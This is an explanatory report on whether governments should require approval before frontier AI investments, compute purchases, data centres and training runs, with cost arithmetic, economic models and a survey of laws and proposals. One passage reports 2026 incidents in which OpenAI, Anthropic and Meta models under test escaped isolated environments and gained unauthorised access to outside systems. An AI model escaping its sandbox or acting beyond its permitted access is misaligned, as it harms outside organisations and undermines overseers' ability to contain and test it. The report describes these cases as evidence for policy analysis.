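# Government approval of large AI training investments and computing power before they go ahead

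## What would a government be approving?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. To make one, a developer raises money, gets specialised chips, puts them in a data centre with enough electricity, and runs them for weeks or months. This computation, called a training run, sets the model's internal numbers, or parameters. The developer then offers the model to users. A government could require approval before any of these steps, and it would be approving something different each time.

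Prior approval is a rule that an activity may not begin until a public authority has permitted it. Regulators already require it for rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) cites these precedents in suggesting that large training runs could one day need approval too. Under a notification rule, a company only has to tell the authority before it starts. If it gives notice in March of a training run planned for April, it can start in April even if nobody has replied. A condition is a term attached to an approval. For example, the authority might permit a new data centre provided that the operator reports every month on how customers use the chips, and withdraw the permit if the reports stop. Under a moratorium, developers cannot apply for permission at all. If a legislature bars every training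 run above a certain size for a year, even a developer with excellent safeguards has to wait.

One of these can turn into another over time. Belfield outlines a path in which governments start with notification, then also require a risk assessment, and only later forbid training runs unless they are assured that the risks are low.

### From money to model

OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, is a good example of the chain because outsiders have watched it closely. It also shows how little of the equipment a model's developer may own.

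The first thing a government could approve is the financing. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, a page from a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development, puts the capital cost of the site at $31.2 billion. OpenAI did not have to raise that sum, because Oracle, the software and cloud company, owns the chips that OpenAI uses there. OpenAI instead commits to a stream of payments. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts its compute spending across all sites at about $50 billion in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Investors and lenders make the decisions at this stage. Outsiders can see a good deal about a public share sale but very little about a private loan. A government refusal would block the sale or loan, but would not affect a company that uses its own cash.

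Next, a buyer orders the chips, often a year or more before using them. Much of the money is spent at this step. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre needs about $38 billion up front and that servers make up 60% of its total cost of ownership. There are few sellers; Belfield counts only one to three companies at many steps of the supply chain. They know the buyer, the quantity and the delivery date. A refusal would stop the delivery, but the buyer might still rent the same kind of chip from someone else.

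The next step a government could approve is construction of the data center. Data Center Dynamics' *OpenAI and Oracle to deploy 64,000 GB200 GPUs at Stargate Abilene* reports that Crusoe is developing the Abilene campus with Oracle on land owned by Lancium. Lockwood, in notes on the site, records a January 2025 application to build a 360.5-megawatt gas plant there for backup power. Construction is the hardest step to hide. Epoch AI reconstructed the site's growth from satellite and drone images, regulatory filings, company statements and a model that estimates the site's power from its cooling equipment. Refusing the building or its power supply is also the bluntest option, since it would stop everything the site might ever do, including ordinary cloud work and running existing models.

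Once the machines are on, customers get access to them by contract. The operator knows which customer has which machines and for how long, but need not know what the customer is computing. If a government refused approval at this stage, it would shut out one customer and leave the site running. The refusal might not save the customer any money. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, owes minimum sums to Google and Amazon whether or not it uses the capacity, but can leave its contract with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, on 90 days' notice after an initial period.

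The developer's own staff carry out training, and outsiders see little of it. We know that GPT-5.5 was trained in Abilene, on Oracle's cloud and Nvidia's GB200 systems, because OpenAI disclosed it afterwards in *Building the compute infrastructure for the intelligence age*. Refusing to approve a training run would stop one model and free the chips for another job. The work becomes visible again at release. OpenAI gave its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, to a limited number of organisations before wider sale, and a regulator could intervene at the same point. By then the developer has spent the money and the model exists, so a refusal would stop sales but not internal use or theft.

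### How large is a training run?

People measure training runs by counting arithmetic. Compute is the processing power used to train or run AI systems, as a quantity that a company can buy, rent and measure. One FLOP is a single floating-point operation, such as multiplying two numbers with decimal places, and the total FLOP gives the size of a run. FLOP/s, operations per second, gives the speed of a chip or of a cluster, which is a group of chips linked closely enough to work on one training run. The size of a run is then a simple product:

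total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × share of peak achieved × seconds

A cluster of 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s (about the speed of Nvidia's H100), has a combined peak of 10^20 FLOP/s. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other. If they average 40% of peak, the cluster performs 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s, and a 90-day training run (7,776,000 seconds) uses about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

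| Chips | Days | Share of peak | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 90 | 40% | 3.1 × 10^26 |
| 100,000 | 30 | 40% | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| 25,000 | 360 | 40% | 3.1 × 10^26 |
| 400,000 | 90 | 40% | 1.2 × 10^27 |
| 100,000 | 90 | 15% | 1.2 × 10^26 |

In theory, a developer with a quarter of the chips can reach the same total by training for four times as long, so a cap on cluster size alone would slow a run without limiting its total compute. The total also depends on the share of peak performance the chips achieve, and the 40% assumed here is on the high side. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15% to 35% for the first stage of training on a Chinese-market version of the H100, and less for later stages. A regulator who knew only the chip count and the dates could misjudge the total by a factor of two or more. The example passes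 10^26 FLOP, a threshold used in several rules and proposals, on its 29th day.

The chip count in the example is realistic. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said about 100,000 or more chips were used to train GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's president said it was the company's first training run to use more than 100,000, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. Those chips are newer and faster than the ones in the example, so the real run probably did more arithmetic per day.

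The example run uses 216 million chip-hours. At the $1.50 to $3.00 an hour that Denain and Wu assume, renting the chips would cost between $320 million and $650 million, perhaps 1% to 2% of what it cost to build Abilene. Epoch AI estimates Abilene's capacity at 1,019,000 H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. If the whole site worked on the example run at the same efficiency, it would finish in about nine days.

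### Who is spending, and whose money is it?

Very few companies work at this scale. Belfield estimated that regulators of frontier AI would need to watch five to ten. Epoch AI's newest estimates cover five developers. By its median estimates for the end of 2025, OpenAI had the most computing capacity, at 1.74 million H100-equivalents, followed by Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI, which had 615,000. These figures are uncertain, and Google DeepMind's could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million. Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI compute probably goes to other users, so requiring permits for large data centres in general would affect many firms that never train a frontier model.

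Construction is also concentrated in a few companies. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that, after their third-quarter results, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected to make $720 billion to $740 billion in capital investments in 2026. Amazon's share is about $220 billion, Google's around $200 billion, Microsoft's $170 billion and Meta's $135 billion to $145 billion. The combined total is nearly three times the level of two years ago, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026). Some of this money is for AI work other than training, and some is not for AI at all.

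The source of the money matters because only outside finance passes through a lender or a securities regulator. Until recently these four firms hardly needed any. In the first nine months of 2026 their operations brought in $498 billion and they spent $496.7 billion on property and equipment, according to a Turkish market report, *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*. (Fitzgerald puts their spending at over $515 billion, possibly because he counts some leased equipment.) By the report's figures, the four together could just about have covered this spending from current income. A year earlier they would have had $144 billion left over.

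The companies look less alike when taken separately. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta invested roughly $161 billion in the third quarter, $45.2 billion more than the cash from their operations. More than a quarter of their spending therefore had to come from savings or outside funding. Alphabet has planned to sell $85 billion of securities and Meta $95 billion. Microsoft covered its own investment from operations and had $18.6 billion left. These figures put limits on the shares of investment funded internally and externally but don't give the exact split, since a firm can borrow while it still has cash and spend the loan the next year.

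Developers without a rich parent company depend far more on outside funding. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in a share sale in November 2026, and SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI, had raised $75 billion in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic had said in June that it could go public once the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, completed its review. In that review, the SEC checks what a company discloses to investors and does not judge whether the money should be spent on training AI.

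Shares are only part of what a government would be approving, because Anthropic gets much of its computing capacity through leases and long purchase contracts. Its amended prospectus lists $900.9 billion of such obligations, mostly for computing, with $70.7 billion due within twelve months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About $161 billion is rent to the chip company Broadcom. Suppliers also invest in Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes an Amazon credit facility that becomes available to Anthropic as Amazon delivers computing capacity.

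A rule requiring consent for new shares and bonds would have applied to Anthropic's listing and would apply to Alphabet's planned sale, but it would not cover Microsoft's data centres. If a developer trains on leased chips, the authority would have to look at how the chips' owner paid for them, since the developer may not have issued any shares or bonds.

### Why a training run is hard to license

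The training run itself would be hard to license, even though it produces the model, because it is difficult to say where a run starts and stops.

Most research computing happens outside the run that produces the released model. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024, or about $500 million out of $5 billion. For two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, they estimate 22.6% and 12.3%. The rest went on experiments at various scales, generating artificial training data, and models that were never released. These estimates cover only three companies and measure spending rather than computation. Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so their share of computation is probably smaller than their share of spending. Even so, a permit for the final run would come after the developer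 had done most of its exploratory work. Requiring a permit for every experiment would cover many small jobs, each possibly far below any sensible size limit.

It is also unclear when a training run ends. After the first long stage, pre-training, developers go on to further stages such as reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens the behavior that scored well. They can repeat these later stages on the same base model and release several products from it. Denain and Wu add the stages together but count a shared base model only once. A licensing authority would need its own rule for whether a second round of reinforcement learning on an approved model requires a second approval. Outside observers may also find it difficult to tell reinforcement learning from serving customers, because both consist largely of the model producing outputs.

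AI companies also use the same chips to serve customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving users in 2025. If final training runs took the same share of research compute as in 2024, they would have used only about 5% of the total. Tom's Hardware calculates from Anthropic's prospectus that serving users took at most 27% of the company's $8.95 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026, while training, research and the company's own use of Claude took at least 66%. Anthropic calls its compute "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it divides it. Different companies can also share a site. According to SpaceX's prospectus, which Willison (2026) quotes, the company is training its Grok 5 model at its Colossus II site while renting Anthropic capacity there and at a sister site for $1.25 billion a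 month. An authority that approved Colossus II for serving customers would have approved the machines for training as well, unless it attached a condition on their use and could check compliance.

One way around this problem is to regulate the use of chips rather than training runs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets its threshold at the use of thousands of AI chips for multiple months, whether to develop a model or to deploy one on a mass scale. Under that definition, nobody has to decide when training ended. But the rule would also cover a company answering ordinary customers' questions on enough chips, even if it never trained a model.

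## Why approve before the money is spent rather than act afterwards?

Most businesses that could injure someone need no permission to operate, but a court can make them pay for any harm they cause. People who want frontier training to require permission argue that developers do not bear the full harm their models could do, that some of that harm would be too large for anyone to compensate, that competition pushes each developer to move early, and that stopping becomes expensive once a developer has committed its capital. Only the last point is a reason to decide before the money is spent. The others would equally support a check later, at the start of training or at release.

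### Who pays for the harm?

A developer keeps the revenue from a successful model, but some of the harm the model does can fall on outsiders, which economists call an externality. A hospital that loses its records to an attacker using the model may never have dealt with the developer. Anthropic tells investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Rivals could be harmed too. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes Anthropic's warning that a serious incident with any company's frontier model could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation for the whole industry. Each developer therefore gets only part of the benefit of its own caution.

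Lawsuits can make a developer pay for the harm it causes, but only up to what it can pay. Suppose a training run has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, and the developer can pay $150 billion. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the expected payout is only $1.5 billion, so a developer that looked only at its own payout would turn down a $2 billion safeguard that removed the risk entirely. The risk and the harm are invented, but the $150 billion is close to the $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and credit lines that Anthropic had at the end of September 2026, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*.

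That overstates the problem somewhat, because the owners would also lose the value of their shares. The market valued Anthropic at around $1.5 trillion when it listed in November, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The risk of losing that much should make owners careful, but their loss would not compensate the victims. An opinion article in Common Dreams, written before the listing, argues more generally that insurance, bonds and compensation funds all depend on someone being able to pay for the harm afterwards. Nobody could pay if the harm were large enough, and nobody would be left to pay after human extinction.

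### Would a careful developer still move early?

A developer might go ahead without more safety work if it expected its rivals to do the same. For example, two developers might each be deciding whether to delay a model by three months for more safety work. The delay costs a developer $1 billion. If only one of them delays, $5 billion of business moves to the other. Each developer that goes ahead without the safety work adds $1.5 billion to the expected accident costs of both. The table gives the results in billions of dollars, with developer A's first.

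| | B delays | B goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| A delays | −1, −1 | −7.5, +3.5 |
| A goes ahead | +3.5, −7.5 | −3, −3 |

A is better off going ahead whatever B does, and the same holds for B, so both go ahead and end up at −3. A rule that made them both wait would leave each better off, at −1, even before counting the harm to outsiders.

Real developers describe their position in similar terms. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September 2026 that the industry must slow the pace at which it improves its models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 the same month to counter OpenAI's momentum, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026). The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as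 ruling out a slowdown by Anthropic alone. The company has a clear commercial reason not to slow down alone, since models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of its revenue in the last quarter before the filing, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

A company has its own reasons to blame rivals for how fast it moves, so these statements are weaker evidence than they look. The argument also works only if the rule binds every serious competitor, which is difficult when some are abroad.

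### What happens once the money is committed?

Suppose a developer expects a new model to earn $1.2 billion, not counting the cost of compute or accidents. The compute costs $1 billion, and the developer expects to lose $300 million itself, on average, from an accident. Before it signs the compute contract, the developer should drop the project, which would lose $100 million on average. Once it signs a contract that charges the same whether or not it uses the chips, it owes the $1 billion either way. Going ahead is then worth $900 million more to the developer than stopping, although the model is just as dangerous as before.

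Anthropic has signed many contracts like this. According to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters report based on a confidential draft of the company's prospectus seen in September 2026, Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade with six partners, and about 80% of that was non-cancelable or payable regardless of use. A different Reuters account in the Korea Times put the whole sum in the coming year, which cannot be right because the payments to Google run to 2033 and those to Amazon to 2036. The total of roughly $900 billion in the November filings covers payments through 2045. About $213.8 billion of this was subject to termination rights or to conditions that still had to be met, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026). The remaining 76% was subject to neither.

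Anthropic could probably afford to stop for a few months, since the payments due in the first year come to less than half of its available funds. But Infobae reports that $447.5 billion is due by the end of 2030, or about $116 billion a year after that first year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was about $17 billion, or $68 billion a year. It therefore needs to grow a great deal just to pay for computing it has already ordered, and most of its revenue comes from recent models. Stopping would hurt others too. If Anthropic fails to pay the leases on one $63 billion batch of equipment, Broadcom could owe up to about $43 billion under a guarantee, UA.News reports.

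The chips would not have to sit idle, though, because Anthropic could move them from a halted training run to serving paying customers. Tom's Hardware quotes the company as saying that customer demand exceeds its available compute. Outside shareholders also can't easily force it to continue the run. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its founders have 50.1% of the votes on most matters. As a public benefit corporation, it must also weigh the interests of people its conduct affects against those of shareholders.

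A milder remedy than approving each investment would be a law requiring every large compute contract to include a right to suspend payment if a public authority orders a pause. Some of Anthropic's commitments already depend on regulatory approvals. Under such a law, suppliers would bear some of the risk of a pause and would presumably charge for it. The article in Common Dreams similarly proposes that licences include a power to pause training that no contract can override.

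### When is liability enough?

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the legal economist Steven Shavell set out four factors that determine whether a society should rely on lawsuits after an accident or on safety rules before it.

The choice depends partly on who understands the risks better. If the people running an activity understand them better than the authority does, it makes sense to let them choose their own precautions and pay for any harm. An AI developer sees its own experiments first, which favours liability over prior approval, but its advantage is smaller than in most industries. Anthropic has warned that, with models contributing to its research, AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", Boston 25 News reports. A government may also know things that no single developer does, such as what happened at a rival or which hostile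 states are trying to steal models.

The case for regulation is stronger when a developer could not pay for the harm it causes, as in the $1 trillion example, or might avoid being sued. A company that suffers a cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used, and if it does, the developer can blame the attacker. If the link between the model and the harm is clear, though, the claim may be strong. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that because AI companies have publicly acknowledged catastrophic risks and committed to safety standards, a court could treat a failure to take basic measures as negligence.

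Liability usually costs less to administer than prior approval, because courts deal only with the cases in which something went wrong, while a regulator has to review all of them. That would be a heavy burden with thousands of developers, but Belfield expected only five to ten. A regulator could manage the files from that many, though it would be short of people able to understand them.

On balance, Shavell's factors favour some regulation of frontier training, but not necessarily prior approval. Fixed safety standards with inspections are also regulation, and they let a developer start without waiting for approval. The factors also allow regulation to be combined with liability. A regulator makes mistakes because it lacks information, and liability fails when the injurer is bankrupt or unidentified, so each can make up for some of the other's failures.

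### A tax or a limit?

A government could also tax compute and let developers decide how much to use. The economist Martin Weitzman compared prices with limits in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). In his model a regulator must fix one or the other in advance, without knowing exactly what compliance will cost. For AI, the quantity could be restraint, meaning the compute that developers keep out of risky training. The advantage of the price over the limit is then:

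Δ = σ² × (B'' + C'') / (2 × C''²)

- Δ is the expected net benefit to society under the tax minus that under the limit. If it is positive, the tax is better.
- σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about the marginal cost of restraint, that is, the cost of one more unit.
- B'' is the slope of the marginal benefit of restraint. It is negative if each further unit of restraint prevents less harm than the one before.
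- C'' is the slope of the marginal cost. It is positive if each further unit costs developers more.

If σ² and C'' are both 1 and B'' is −0.5, Δ is (−0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.25, so the tax is better. If B'' is −3 instead, Δ is (−3 + 1) / 2 = −1, so the limit is better.

Suppose restraint turns out to cost one unit more at the margin than the regulator expected. Under a limit, developers must still deliver the planned amount of restraint. Under a tax, they deliver one unit less. Marginal benefit equalled expected marginal cost at the planned amount, so those two cancel, leaving the tax with a saving of 0.5 in costs minus extra harm of 0.25 when B'' is −0.5 or 1.5 when it is −3. The tax therefore does better in the first case and the limit in the second. A limit is safer when a small mistake in quantity does a lot of damage, for example if slightly more compute takes a model past a dangerous capability.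 If harm grows steadily with compute, as ordinary fraud might, a tax avoids forcing developers into very expensive cuts. Applying the formula to frontier training requires guessing the slopes.

The model leaves out much of what makes AI difficult. It treats compute as a measure of danger, assumes smooth curves and full compliance, and gives the regulator no chance to learn and adjust. Uncertainty about the size of the harm is probably the largest uncertainty here, but it does not appear in the formula and affects the choice only if it is correlated with uncertainty about costs. The limit is also a single number, whereas an approval authority looks at each project separately. If the authority could tell a careless developer from a careful one, it could refuse the first and accept the second, even for runs of the same size.

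### How good would the reviewers have to be?

Suppose an authority receives 100 applications, of which 2 are dangerous. Its reviewers catch 80% of the dangerous ones and wrongly refuse 5% of the safe ones. On average, they stop 1.6 dangerous projects, let through 0.4, and refuse 4.9 safe ones, so about three out of four refusals are mistakes.

Approval is worthwhile, before counting the losses from delay, if 1.6 × H is greater than 4.9 × L, where H is the harm avoided by stopping a dangerous project and L is the benefit lost by refusing a safe one. H must therefore be more than about 3.1 times L. If a wrongly refused model would have been worth $10 billion to society, the expected harm from each dangerous project would have to be more than about $31 billion.

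| Dangerous applications | Dangerous ones caught | Safe ones refused | H must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 80% | 5% | 3.1 × L |
| 2% | 50% | 20% | 19.6 × L |
| 0.1% | 80% | 5% | 62 × L |
| 10% | 80% | 5% | 0.6 × L |

Much of the disagreement about prior approval comes from different views of H and of the share of projects that are dangerous, and better reviewers cannot settle it. Someone who expects catastrophes in the trillions may accept even the third row, while someone who thinks the worst likely outcome is a costly data breach may find the first row too much.

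The benefits lost could be large. In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, Castro objects that developers release models every few months, while US safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years. He also expects approval to become political, with companies competing for political favour rather than on technical merit. The calculation probably overstates the loss from a single refusal, because the developer could fix the problem and apply again, and its customers could use another model in the meantime. It also overstates the gain if a refused developer trains abroad instead.

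### Can anyone judge a model that does not exist yet?

Reviewers might do much worse than 80%. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that even sophisticated advance assessments cannot reliably anticipate harms that appear only when people use a system, so the law needs stronger remedies after the fact. This objection is hardest to answer for approval of financing, because an authority reviewing a share sale would have to judge models that the developer has not yet designed.

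The difficulty of judging a model that doesn't exist yet matters less if the authority judges the developer's precautions instead. Before a run starts, an inspector can check who has access to the model, whether the test environment connects to the internet, and who can stop the run. A condition could require the developer to halt for tests at fixed points during training. Waiting for better information also carries a risk. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) cites the legal scholar Matthew Scherer's view that the difficulty of controlling an AI system makes it harder to limit harm once it is built, but no harder to regulate its development beforehand.

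### Why not wait until release?

At release the authority would have an actual model to test. The developer would have finished its research, and a refusal would still keep the product off the market. If the danger comes mainly from customers misusing models, release is probably the better time to require approval.

In several incidents in 2026, AI models caused harm during testing, which a rule that applied only to sales would not have covered. According to MeriTalk's report on a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders, OpenAI models under test broke out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later acknowledged that the system had also accessed four other publicly available services. Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models reached the internet from outside evaluators' test environments and gained unauthorised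 access to real organisations' systems. A Meta model hacked another company after a mistake in a test set-up gave it internet access.

These cases are good evidence for controls before release, but weaker evidence for requiring approval of the investment. The models were already running, and isolating the tests better might have been enough to prevent the incidents. An authority approving the data centre or the share sale a year earlier would have had no particular reason to foresee a badly configured test. A release rule that required more testing without securing the tests could even make such incidents more common.

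Castro opposes government approval of releases as well. He would rather the US government fund its Center for AI Standards and Innovation to test models in partnership with developers. This would give the government information without the power to block a release. The test environments would still need to be secure.

### Would a cheaper tool do?

Taxes, liability and insurance all let training go ahead without a permit, and they can be combined. Shavell (2011), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, recommends using liability in full and adding a tax to make up for cases where people who cause harm are not sued. The tax has to be based on something the government can measure beforehand, such as compute, so a careful developer and a careless one using the same amount of compute would pay the same tax.

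Other proposals would reduce liability. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that developers who join a private oversight scheme be protected from tort claims (civil claims for harm) when users misuse their models. Developers would still be liable for harm from their own use of the models and under existing statutes. This would make the public safer only if the private overseers were stricter than the courts would have been.

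Insurance can cover damages that a developer cannot pay. But a company that could never pay in full has little reason to insure against damages it would escape paying anyway, so *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) concludes that the law would have to make insurance compulsory. Insurers would then have to set premiums for AI catastrophes with almost no past losses to base them on, and their reviewers, like the government's, would have to judge a model before it exists. If a developer could not start training without insurance, an insurer could stop the run by refusing cover, just as a regulator could by refusing approval.

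## Which proposals would require permission to train, and what does the law require now?

A developer can start a frontier training run in the United States, the European Union or China without government approval. The EU requires notice of very large runs, and China reviews many AI services before the public can use them. The US once had a reporting rule for training, but President Donald Trump revoked it, and the current federal process is a voluntary review before release. A law requiring permission to train would therefore have no working precedent in AI law. Proposals so far differ widely in how much compute would trigger the requirement.

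### The law in force

The EU AI Act comes closest to regulating training. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its developer has used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount, or of learning that the model will reach it. The 100,000-chip run in the first section would pass 10^25 FLOP on its third day. Its developer would have planned the compute well ahead, so the notice could be due before the run began.

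After that, the developer must test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that break these rules up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a company to withdraw a model from the EU market, but it cannot withhold permission to train one. The rules apply to companies that put models on that market, so they would usually not cover a model a developer trained elsewhere and kept for its own use.

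The US rule covered training more directly. Under President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, companies had to tell the government about planned and ongoing training of models above 10^26 FLOP, how they protected the models from theft, and what their safety tests found. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was only 10^23 FLOP. Anyone with a cluster capable of more than 10^20 FLOP/s, or about 100,000 H100 chips, had to report its location and computing power. The order did not require companies to get the government's permission to train, and President Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025.

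In June 2026 he signed his own order, which created a voluntary process for developers to share frontier models with the government before public release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Developers can decline to take part, and those that take part have already trained the model. California's 2025 frontier AI law (SB 53) is compulsory, but it requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report on new models when they release them, and neither step requires the state's permission.

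China's rules also apply at release. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a company offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion must assess its security and register its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, companies wait for the regulator to accept the filing, so the process works much like an approval. The measures exempt research and internal use that does not serve the public in mainland China, so a company can train a model first and register the service afterwards.

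### How a training licence would work

The campaign group ControlAI wants to prevent the development of superintelligence. Its *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes turning the existing national AI safety institutes into independent regulators that would issue separate licences for training, computing and applications.

Under ControlAI's proposal, a developer that wanted to carry out the example run on rented chips would first need a training licence, which would be required above 10^25 FLOP. It would have to give the regulator a detailed plan for reducing risks, including how it would shut down a system that turned out to be too dangerous. The data centre's operator would need a separate compute licence, because its machines exceed 10^17 FLOP/s. To keep that licence, the operator would have to track its hardware and check who its customers are. A developer that avoided the regulator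 would therefore also have to find an operator willing to break the terms of its licence.

Once the model existed, another company would apply for an application licence to build a product on it. Approval would be automatic unless the company's changes made the model significantly more capable. This partly addresses the problem of deciding when training ends, because later training that added new abilities would need fresh approval, though somebody would still have to measure how much more capable the model had become.

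A board within the regulator, advised by scientists, would set the thresholds and could order a model shut down. ControlAI would also ban some systems regardless of size. One ban covers any AI whose developer has no safety case, meaning a structured argument, with evidence, that a specific activity is acceptably safe. Another would stop AI systems from improving or developing other AI systems. This second ban would disrupt the industry immediately, because frontier developers already use their models in research. Taken literally, it might even stop a developer from using a model to write training code, although the board could presumably define the ban more narrowly.

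A developer can write the plan for a training licence in advance, but much of the evidence for a safety case is available only after testing. ControlAI does not explain how strong the case would have to be before training starts. Depending on that standard, the licence could be anything from a formality to something close to a ban.

### Where would the limits be?

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI through its hardware, most of them meant for international agreements. Four of the eight set compute thresholds. Al Ramiah and colleagues would prohibit runs above a limit. Scher and colleagues drafted a treaty to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. Miotti and colleagues set out ControlAI's wider plan in *A Narrow Path*, and Aguirre proposes caps in *Keep the Future Human*. The chip numbers below assume 10^15 FLOP/s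 per H100.

| Proposal | Total FLOP: licensed or monitored | Total FLOP: prohibited | Cluster: licensed or monitored | Cluster: prohibited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | – | 10^25 | – | – |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 (monitored) | 10^24 | 16 H100s (monitored) | – |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^25 (licensed) | 10^27 | 10^17 FLOP/s, or 100 H100s | 10^19 FLOP/s, or 10,000 H100s |
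| Aguirre | 10^25 (licensed) | 10^27 | 10^18 FLOP/s, or 1,000 H100s | 10^20 FLOP/s, or 100,000 H100s |

The example run, at 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP, would be illegal under the first two proposals. Its total computation would qualify for a licence under the other two, but Miotti and colleagues would prohibit the cluster because it has ten times as many chips as they allow. The cluster is exactly at Aguirre's cap. OpenAI's Abilene site has about ten times the computing power Aguirre would allow and a hundred times what Miotti and colleagues would, although a site can contain several separate clusters.

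A cap on cluster size also limits how quickly a developer can reach the cap on total compute. A cluster at Aguirre's limit, working at 40% of its peak, would take about 289 days to reach his cap on total compute. At the limit that Miotti and colleagues set, the same calculation gives nearly eight years. Hardly any developer would wait that long, so in their plan the cluster cap restricts training more than the cap on total compute does. It would also give a government that discovered a forbidden run months or years to stop it.

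The chip numbers depend on which operations a regulator counts. An H100 performs roughly twice as many operations per second if the numbers are stored less precisely, so a rule that doesn't specify the precision could be off by a factor of two. Newer chips are also faster. One rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips can perform about 1.8 × 10^17 FLOP/s, so its owner would already need a compute licence under ControlAI's proposal.

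That would bring in far more applicants than the handful of frontier developers. A hundred H100s draw about 0.1 megawatts and fit in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide with more power than that. Most probably don't have a hundred AI chips, but the regulator would have to find out which do.

The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues is stricter still. Governments that joined would declare their existing AI chips and move them into monitored facilities. Inspectors would have access to the chips, and other checks would include cameras, power measurements and rerunning declared computations to see whether the results match. If inspectors could not verify what some machines were doing, the operator would have to switch those machines off. Koopmanschap and Barten describe training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP as monitored rather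 than licensed, but they also list approval by an authority before training among the draft's measures. Nobody could get permission to train above 10^24 FLOP. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on the stages after pre-training would stop developers from improving an existing model with a great deal of extra compute.

At the rental prices used earlier, 10^22 FLOP costs between $10,000 and $21,000, which a university research group could afford. At the same prices, 10^25 FLOP costs $10 million to $21 million, and 10^26 costs ten times that. The lowest threshold makes sense only to someone who thinks superintelligence is likely and that small experiments could bring it closer. Someone mainly worried about next year's largest models could set the threshold at 10^26 and regulate far fewer people.

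Any compute threshold set in law will probably cover more developers over time. Chips get cheaper, so more companies can afford a run of a given size. Better training methods also reduce the compute needed for a dangerous capability, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the threshold would have to fall to keep covering runs that could produce one. A regulator with ten applicants in its first year should therefore expect many more later, unless it raises the threshold and accepts that some dangerous runs will escape review.

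### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On September 23, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced a bill that would write much of this into US law. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence could regulate it.

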